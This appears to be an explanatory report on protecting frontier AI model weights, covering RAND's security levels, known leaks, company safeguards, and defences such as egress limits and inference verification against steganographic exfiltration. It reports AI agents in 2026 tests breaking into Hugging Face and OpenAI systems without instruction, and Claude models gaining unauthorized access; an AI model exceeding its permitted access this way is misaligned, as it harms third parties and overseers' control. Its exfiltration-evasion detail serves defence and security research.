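**Mistral, 2024.** RAND's possible second case is a leak from the French developer Mistral. RAND cites a press report that the company's chief executive had confirmed the leak of a model approaching GPT-4's performance. It also describes this leak as irreversible.

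In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company's AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority*. The article's account of the breach doesn't mention model weights.

The best-documented theft by an insider is Linwei Ding's theft of trade secrets from Google, where he was a software engineer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he took information about the company's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but does not list model weights. The material would have helped someone build the machines needed to train and run a large model, which a thief with only the weights would still lack.

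The indictment alleged that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Meanwhile, he took part in investor meetings for one Chinese start-up and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his identification card while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at the office.

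In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison. He considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

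The case shows that an employee could move confidential files out of a leading technology company for almost a year. It is weaker evidence that someone could steal weights the same way, because 1,000 documents take up far less space than a large model, and RAND expects the size of the weights to make theft easier to notice or prevent.

In 2026, forum members reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. They did not need a copy of the model to do this, and the reports describe no theft of its weights.

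### Why silence proves little

None of these cases involved an outsider breaking into a developer's systems and taking the weights of a leading model. Such a theft could have happened without becoming public. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner would not find anything missing. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a victim that finds out may prefer not to tell its customers and investors.

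The most capable attackers are the hardest to detect. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore thinks its scores, which rest partly on known attacks, may underestimate the threat.

If most thefts stay secret, the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a certain model at 20%. If only one in ten such thefts ever became public, the lack of a report should lower that estimate to about 18%. If nine in ten became public, it should lower the estimate to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but RAND's interviews suggest that state thefts are closer to the first case.

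Anyone can see when a model's weights are online, as LLaMA's were, so the public record is probably a fair count of public leaks. It probably misses many cases in which weights reached only one government. The small number of known thefts could also mean that few attackers have tried, since open-weight models are free and distillation is often easier than a break-in.

### AI agents as attackers

RAND's classes are based largely on the number of skilled people behind an attack. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can now do some of these people's work. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. No one had told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

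The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The listed material does not include model weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, though this does not rule out copying. The company also found no bulk copying from its databases. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that such a finding covers only the logs that investigators reviewed.

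The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. Both kinds of access would help an intruder looking for weights, but neither shows that the agents reached or copied any weights.

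An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, does not settle the question. At OpenAI's request, they examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents' renewed attack on OpenAI's network lasted from 13 to 19 July. OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights and announced tighter control over access to weights in general. Both are sensible precautions after a breach and do not imply a theft.

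The agents found and combined several previously unknown software flaws within days. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of finding and using even one, and a lone professional 20% to 40%. Its estimate rose to 60% or more only at OC3, with up to ten professionals and $1 million. The lower estimates are probably out of date for anyone who has comparable agents.

Few attackers had such agents in July 2026. The research model was not for sale, and the agents that carried out the attack used an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public services would have flagged the activity as unsafe. However, it expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and an open model's users can remove its safeguards. A thief who stole the weights of such a capable model could use the model to attack another developer.

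AI agents are less helpful for bribing an engineer or entering a building, so the change mainly affects RAND's digital categories. Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools.

The breach also added a new kind of insider. RAND's examples of insiders are people, such as a senior researcher, but these agents began inside OpenAI's research environment with credentials the company had given them. A monitoring tool flagged their activity on 27 June, and the on-call staff let the test continue. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

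## What security does a developer need against each kind of thief?

RAND matches each of its five classes of attacker with a security level. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop an amateur, while one at SL5 might stop a top-priority operation by a leading cyber power. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. RAND assigned each measure to the level for the weakest class of attacker with a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it counters. Programmes to catch disloyal staff begin at SL3, for example, because criminal syndicates have a good chance of bribing an employee, while amateurs and lone professionals have little chance.

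The lists of measures show roughly the minimum that experts would expect at each level. RAND does not intend them as a complete standard, and a company may reach the same level in other ways. RAND is less confident about SL5, the highest level. It says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

### The five levels

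| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker to stop | Amateur | Professional making a moderate or untargeted effort | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy or insider | State agency on a standard operation | Leading cyber power on a top-priority operation |
| Weight storage | Inside the company, with encryption where practical | Only on servers, with copies tracked | Central store on dedicated devices | Isolated store | Completely isolated network, except for models in production |
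| Staff | Basic training | Regular training and drills | Insider-threat programme | Occasional integrity tests | Supervision of everyone with access |
| Testing | Internal reviews | Outside reviews and bug bounties | Elite outside team that sees designs and code | Deliberate attempts to steal the weights | Active search for crucial unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | No set number | No set number | 2 | 4 | 8 |

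A company can reach SL1 largely by using modern products properly, with multi-factor login, access logs and regular updates. RAND advises companies at this level to buy established security tools, because a tool they build themselves is more likely to introduce a flaw than to fix one.

SL2 requires good security practice on every system, since a professional thief looks for one the developer has overlooked. Employees doing sensitive work log in with physical security keys, data centres admit only authorized people, and qualified staff are always available to respond to an intrusion. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

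At SL3, the company has to assume that the attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about, so it leaves as little as possible to attack. It lets fewer people and programs reach the weights, has guards search the premises for intruders and hidden devices, and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also sets up decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them.

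State agencies may know of many software flaws that defenders don't, so at SL4 a developer no longer relies on software alone at critical points. Hardware has to enforce the most important rules, including a cap on how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Nobody may bring a phone or other device near the machines. The company vets its investors, and its security team can refuse compromises that other departments want.

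For SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that of top-secret government material. The company makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it protects executives and staff who handle sensitive material. If a critical fault stops an isolated system, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the cause, even if this prolongs the outage.

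### How the main measures work

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can target the least protected one. Copies can multiply because developers use a model in training, research, internal work and the public API, and sometimes on another organization's premises. The developer first has to find all the copies, confine them to a few monitored systems and watch its network for new ones. Without a full list of copies, it can't tell whether its other security measures protect them all.

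Since most employees don't need the file of weights, a company can require them to use an interface, a program that runs the model but has no command for copying the weights. A researcher might submit training examples and receive test results for the fine-tuned model without opening the file. RAND recommends keeping this program simple, with as little outside code as possible, so that engineers can check all of it for flaws.

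RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights impossible to secure unless that number fell sharply, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. To illustrate why the number matters, suppose each person with access has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or helping a thief. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then 63% with 1,000 such people and 3% with 30. A well-designed interface eases the dispute by letting many people use the model while very few can access the weights file.

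Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions lowers the risk further. In the same example, the chance that two or more of the 30 would turn dishonest in one year is 0.04%, and they would still have to find each other. The benefit shrinks if the approvers don't read the requests, or if an intruder controls both their computers.

An insider-threat programme screens employees, trains them and monitors for unusual behaviour. Linwei Ding uploaded confidential Google files for almost a year, the kind of pattern that monitoring should catch. But monitoring also affects honest employees. Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, the experts disagreed most about those that would harm productivity, collaboration or company culture.

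Separating networks stops an intruder who has broken into an employee's email from moving straight to the weights. A company can start by blocking traffic between departments, then block all outgoing connections except those on an approved list, and finally disconnect a network from the outside world. Even complete separation can fail, because an attacker might corrupt a device that staff later carry inside.

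Red-teaming, in which outsiders attack the system as a test, shows whether these measures work together. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded team that can see the system's design and code and also plays the part of a dishonest employee. Giving the testers inside knowledge makes sense because a real attacker may have studied the system for longer than its developers did. If the testers fail to break in, that is still limited evidence of security, since a state could spend years on an operation that the testers had only weeks to try.

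When one layer of defence fails, others can still stop the attacker. If an attacker could defeat any single layer 80% of the time, the attack would succeed 64% of the time against two independent layers, 41% against four and 17% against eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, an attacker who takes over that account doesn't have to defeat them separately.

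### Time, money and research speed

RAND expects cost and effort to rise significantly with each level. It expects companies to sacrifice much more productivity and convenience for SL4 than for SL3. SL5 would require them to rethink how they build data centres, and some of the work might take years.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, because companies would first have to develop several of the measures, probably with help from national security agencies. RAND generally recommends completing one level before spending heavily on the next, but a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years has to start the slowest work early, such as obtaining a building or a supply of trustworthy hardware.

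### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ties security to two levels of capability. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of risk. For High models, OpenAI promised layered defences, strictly limited access, approval from several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular outside audits. The framework refers to external and internal adversaries but does not commit OpenAI to withstanding any particular class of them, such as foreign intelligence agencies.

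OpenAI promised safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release, and expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in GPT-6 Astra. Eleven days later, it still described that update as future work, so it was working out the security requirements for the model while already developing it.

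The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to keep weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but warns that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. By July 2027, it intends to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic withholds details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full text with its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot judge how demanding the list is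 or how much of it Anthropic has completed.

### What the companies have done

Both companies tightened their security in 2026, and their own accounts give some idea of what this required. In April, Anthropic made security a company-wide priority that could take precedence over research. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published that August, the company saw its Mythos model as a target for well-resourced attackers and was using AI agents on a scale that its older access controls could not handle.

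Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. Anthropic does not state how many accounts lost access to the weights or how many still have it.

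The August post followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models with internet access. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, but acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since tightened its rules for outside testers.

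OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists the company's standard protections. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and its access controls include approval by several people and detailed logs. Only authorized staff can use the interfaces to the model's parameters, and OpenAI limits how often they can use them. It also screens employees and contractors and looks for unusual activity.

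OpenAI added further requirements for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised stronger protection and encryption of weights, isolated test environments, and tighter limits on network and tool access. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described network controls designed so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

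OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from this work. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and did not restart a larger training run until 28 August. OpenAI also estimates that its ongoing monitoring of how models behave in research, which covers data theft among other things, uses about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored.

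By November, OpenAI was training its leading models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes barriers that cut the entire training cluster off from the internet, and continuous tests in which OpenAI's strongest models try to get out. This is stricter than blocking outgoing traffic by default, which allows approved exceptions. But a developer can't isolate a model that serves the public this way, because customers have to receive its answers.

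Both companies now have to guard against their own models as well as outsiders. Anthropic lists its models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside the usual one of weight theft. Many defences help against both. For example, blocking outgoing traffic hinders both human intruders and AI agents, and removing unnecessary access rights leaves them less to exploit.

### What outsiders have checked

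Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI does, though, undergo SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of time. It is also certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These checks can reveal a missing procedure or a rule that staff ignore, but they do not show that a company could withstand a state agency trying to steal its weights.

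OpenAI's framework also provides for red-teaming and penetration tests, some by outsiders. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the 2025 framework for offering too little public evidence from these tests. It called for transparent external audits, or at least statements that competent testers had tried a named attack and failed. It also called for OpenAI to disclose security incidents, identify the attackers it planned to withstand, and prepare an option for SL5. Publishing every test result could help a thief, but a company could report the type of attacker and the outcome without revealing how its defences work.

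The only public estimates of the companies' current levels are second-hand. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its requests for comment.

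The estimate is plausible despite the stronger measures both companies have announced. A thief chooses the least secure route, so a company could keep its training cluster off the internet, as SL5 requires for weight storage, and still fall below SL3 because a supplier is poorly protected. If the estimate is right, neither company can count on stopping a standard operation by a capable state, and a company just below SL3 may not reliably stop a criminal syndicate either.

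A company's unchanged defences can also become less effective, because AI agents make attackers more capable. Defences that could stop an ordinary criminal group in 2024 may no longer stop one with capable agents.

### Preparing for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants to make SL5, the highest security level, available before developers need it. Its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), said in *Security* that its roughly 40 members from across the industry aimed to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* now reports more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders.

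Having the option of SL5 is less demanding than operating at it every day. The group wants a developer to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. This requires the developer to prepare buildings, hardware and staff years in advance, but it can put off the most disruptive restrictions on research until a model justifies them.

The group's first standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in May and concentrates on the parts that take longest. It contains 43 controls in ten families and builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Its target date is 2028 or 2029. The weights would stay in "enclaves", each confined to one facility with physical limits on outgoing data. The facilities would follow part of the US rules for buildings that hold classified information. Connections between them would pass through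 two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic.

This plan has few public results so far, and the standard is still at an early version, 0.1. Anthropic's experience shows that the practical work is difficult. In May 2026, after early discussions, the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and run real work in it to measure the loss of productivity, but it has not published that measurement. Anthropic prioritised other work over the physical security such a system would need, but planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

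The timetable may be too slow. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, at least a year before the standard's target date. States would have strong reasons to steal a model that could do this. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5. RAND's 2024 analysis, with Nevo as lead author, also predicted that companies would need government help.

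### Is it possible to stop a determined state?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed claimed that no system could be a significant obstacle to a leading cyber power's top-priority operation. Their view is supported by RAND's list of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, which includes American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Even agencies that specialize in secrecy have lost their own hacking tools, so a commercial developer has little reason to expect to prevent every breach.

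Model weights are also harder to protect than a secret that can stay in storage, because the developer uses them constantly. Processors load the weights to answer customers, engineers repair the machines, and requests arrive from strangers worldwide. RAND's SL5 isolates weights completely only when they are not in production, and RAND concluded that companies would need more research before they could serve customers at that level. In 2024, RAND did not consider it feasible to use off-the-shelf products and standard methods to defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

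At the other extreme, some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. The disagreement among experts shows that no one can prove much about the top levels.

Security can still be worthwhile even if a determined state would eventually steal the weights. Even the leading cyber powers can run only a few top-priority operations, so a developer that reaches SL4 forces such a state to choose between the weights and something else it badly wants. The same measures also keep out the many criminals and smaller states that can't mount an operation on that scale.

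Delaying a theft has value too, because a model's lead does not last. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears eight months after a developer finishes its own. A thief who steals the weights after one month has them seven months before everyone else can download something similar. If better defences delay the theft to six months after the model is finished, the thief's advantage lasts only two months. The benefit of delay disappears if the intruder remains in the network and copies the next model on the day it is ready, so a developer must also find and remove intruders.

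Detecting a theft is useful even when the developer failed to prevent it. The developer can't recover the copy, but it can warn governments and other likely targets. SL4 includes hardware protection for monitoring logs, which makes it harder for an intruder to erase evidence of the theft.

These arguments are good reasons to reach SL3 quickly and begin work on SL4. The case for SL5 depends more on the model, since the protection would be very expensive and might still fail. RAND leaves that choice open, because its levels describe what security can achieve, not how much a particular model needs.

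### Know-how outside the weights

A developer could keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose the techniques and know-how behind them, which RAND calls "algorithmic insights". For a rival with enough chips, a better training method may be more useful than a stolen model, because it can help with every later model. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system exposed design details of this kind.

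In their July 2026 analysis, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights, six more than RAND listed for weights. They sort them into nine categories and propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker.

Many of the measures that protect weights work poorly for insights. An insight may be in code, a design document, a chat message and several people's memories at once, whereas a company can keep a weights file in one store. Researchers have to know a method to apply it, though they can use a model without seeing its weights. A cap on outgoing data does little when the secret fits into a few lines of code, and a company can't require two people to approve a private conversation.

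The analysis therefore relies mainly on compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people or systems have access to a complete insight. One team might know how the company selects its training data and another how it adjusts the training process, so a spy in either team would learn only part of the method. However, honest researchers would also see less of each other's work, so they may repeat experiments or miss a useful connection.

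ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary business security and the rule that people see only what they need for their work. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, separate network areas, checks on suppliers and controls on insider risk. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could require government support and years of preparation.

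Few researchers would welcome such conditions, and a company that imposed them on everyone could lose the people who produce its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the burden of protecting it, rather than recommending one security level for everything. A developer could therefore isolate the team working on one important training method while other teams work normally.

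## Can weights be protected while the model is running?

A developer can encrypt stored weights, so that a thief who copies the file also needs the key. A running model is harder to protect, because the processors need usable weights in memory and the server must send answers to customers. An intruder who controls the server may be able to read the weights from memory and send them out over the same connection. Developers can limit how much data leaves the server, check what it sends, or hide the memory from whoever operates the machine. Each of these defences is designed for a particular kind of thief and does little against others.

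### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps the amount of data that may leave a server or network in a given time. It hinders theft because weights are far larger than the answers customers read. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Sending it through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second would take ten million seconds, or about 116 days. If the thief first compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, the transfer would take under 12 days.

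The limit is meant for a thief who has broken into the server but has to take the weights out over the network. It doesn't stop an employee who can plug in a storage device. It also fails if the intruder can change the setting, which is why RAND's SL4 calls for hardware to enforce the limit.

A provider can't set the limit lower than its customers need. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes a second is enough to send 25,000 tokens a second. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day needs nearly 12 megabytes a second, and an intruder who took over that whole connection could copy out the one-terabyte model in a day.

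*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) classifies thefts by how much time they leave the defender. An intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each may finish before anyone can respond, so a provider needs to cap its total outgoing traffic as well as each machine's. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to find the intruder. If it takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth stealing by the end. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that the company already uses egress limits.

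### How small can a thief make the weights?

Developers normally compress a model so that it still runs quickly. A thief can accept decompression that is slow and takes a lot of computation, because it only has to happen once. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this helps a thief compress the weights. They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical ones. They then compressed the remaining errors in a similar way. After decompressing the weights, they trained the model further to repair the damage from compression.

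The table shows results for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. AQLM is a leading compression method designed for normal use.

| Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Score with the new method | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | None | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 24.1% |

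Random guessing scores about 25%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same repair training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in the model's original training.

The method did less well on a larger, seven-billion-weight model. The model's score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about three bits per weight, no better than with AQLM, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The researchers repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, so more training might have recovered more. They also suggest that a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B may be possible, but they based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not fully evaluate the compressed model.

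Many providers already store each weight in eight bits instead of 16, so a thief gains less by compressing them further. Going from eight bits to 1.15 shrinks the file sevenfold, so the theft in the one-terabyte example would take about 17 days instead of 116.

Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take if the defender inspects all outgoing data, so that the thief has to hide the weights in normal answers to fake accounts. Their formula is

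days needed = (model size × fraction left after compression) ÷ (data per user per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can hide weights).

They assume a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and answers in which up to a tenth of the data can carry hidden material. The times below come from applying the formula at those upper limits.

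| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compression also makes the thief more likely to finish before anyone notices. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, a text-only theft succeeds 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it.

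Several of these assumptions favour the thief. A 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per weight, and the small model had already lost much of its ability at 0.58 bits. The 200,000 accounts are about eight times the roughly 24,000 that Anthropic found in the distillation campaigns against Claude. With 24,000 accounts and the same daily use per account, stealing the compressed weights through text would take more than four years. The formula also keeps the daily chance of detection the same no matter how much data the thief moves.

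The table shows that the type of output matters as much as compression. A provider can therefore run the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, voice and video, and cap the traffic between them. The servers that hold the language model's weights then need to send out only text. Brown and colleagues also cite a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to compress the model's answers, so that the provider can lower the limit on outgoing data without slowing the service.

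Changes to the weights were less successful. Fine-tuning a model to resist compression made its weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Another defence regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. This is possible because some parts of a network depend only on the product of two sets of weights, just as 6 × 4 and 8 × 3 both make 24. But a thief can use the unchanged product to convert the pieces to a common form. Recovering useful weights for one layer this way took little computing, though rebuilding a whole model appeared much harder.

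### Detecting weights hidden in ordinary answers

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside harmless-looking material. An intruder could do this by steering a model's choice of words. Each answer might still read normally, so filters that look for strange text could miss the message. Rinberg and colleagues propose inference verification, which checks whether the model would really have chosen those words.

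A language model chooses each token partly at random. Suppose it gives "cat" a probability of 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%. In one common method, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 gives "cat", one between 0.6 and 0.9 gives "dog", and a higher one gives "fox". The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so another computer with the same model, request and seed should make the same choices. If the number was 0.72 but the answer contains "fox" instead of "dog", the server has a fault or someone has tampered with the answer.

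The provider records every request, answer and seed. A separate verification server then recomputes a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates any large differences.

However, uncompromised computers sometimes produce different results from the same input. They round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends partly on how many requests a processor is handling at once. The probability of "cat" might be 0.60001 in one run and 0.59999 in another. If the random number used to choose the word falls between the two, both "cat" and "dog" are valid results, and an intruder can pick whichever one sends the desired hidden bit.

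Answers generated from the same prompt and seed diverge at few points. Rinberg and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to one prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using the same seed each time, and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on the map had only one continuation. The figure was 99.8% for a Llama model on hardware they controlled.

The paper models the theft as a game to work out how much an intruder could still send. An attacker inside the server receives a random string of *n* bits, representing the weights, and writes an answer. A checker either flags the answer or lets it through. An accomplice outside, who may know the seed, tries to reconstruct the string. The attackers win if the accomplice gets every bit right and the checker raises no flag. A secure checker rarely flags honest answers and gives the attackers almost no better chance than guessing, which succeeds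 with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

The number of answers the checker would accept limits what the attackers can send. If it would accept *K* different answers, one answer can carry at most log₂ *K* bits, whatever code the attackers use. For an answer made of many tokens, this gives

hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂ *Aₜ*,

where *Aₜ* is the number of tokens the checker would accept at position *t*. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries at most one bit. Without any check, each token could carry about 16 bits.

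The checker scores each token by how plausibly rounding could have produced it. In tests with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score, so treating every badly scored token as an attack would cause many false alarms. In the main test, the checker therefore classed a low-scoring token as suspicious if it was among the model's eight most likely choices, since such a token can carry at most three bits. It classed other low-scoring tokens as dangerous.

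The researchers tested this on 500 prompts from real chats, with four open models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder who avoided detection could send less than 0.5% of the data an unchecked server could. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would therefore take over 200 days instead of one. Tenfold compression would cut this to about 20 days, so verification works best together with an egress limit. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, even the compressed theft would take roughly six years.

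The paper gives two inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. If errors were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain at least one false flag about 5% of the time at the lower rate and 99% of the time at the higher one. At either rate, a provider would have to look for patterns across many answers before acting.

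Rinberg and colleagues argue that verification needs little extra computing, but they don't measure how much. A verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as efficient as writing it token by token. It also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If checking an answer took a fifth of the computing needed to generate it, a provider that checked 1% of its answers would use 0.2% more computing.

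This defence assumes a powerful intruder who controls the inference server and works with outside customers. It works only if the intruder cannot alter the verification server, the logs or the seeds, or predict which answers the provider will check. It also does not cover other signals, such as deliberate delays between tokens. The verification server is easier to defend than the inference server because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly and can send out little more than its verdicts.

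*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a later version of the method that a provider can check after every answer while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen level. It quickly caught attackers who ignored the seed, but within 250 answers it did not catch some who accounted for the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. Stealing a whole model at that rate would be very slow, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only 12,800 tokens at 0.02 bits per token. A thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights might need only its key, so the developer should keep such keys off the inference server.

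*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker who chooses prompts carefully can reduce the protection from a 200-fold slowdown to about 100-fold.

The method also protects very large services less well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with a remaining leak of 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, an intruder who controlled all the output could send 40 million bits a second and remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Eliminating the rounding differences would help more than better scoring. Computers can already produce identical results if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same, so the provider would have to reproduce those conditions on the verification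 server.

### Running a model on someone else's hardware

Many developers rent processors from cloud companies, whose administrators and software could read the weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe an arrangement that combines Intel processors with Nvidia graphics processors. A developer can use such a system to deliver weights in these steps:

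1. The developer sends the weights to the machine in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The machine starts a virtual computer whose memory the main processor encrypts. The cloud company's software never receives the keys to this memory.
3. The main processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which would change if anyone altered the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The graphics processor provides its own signed report.
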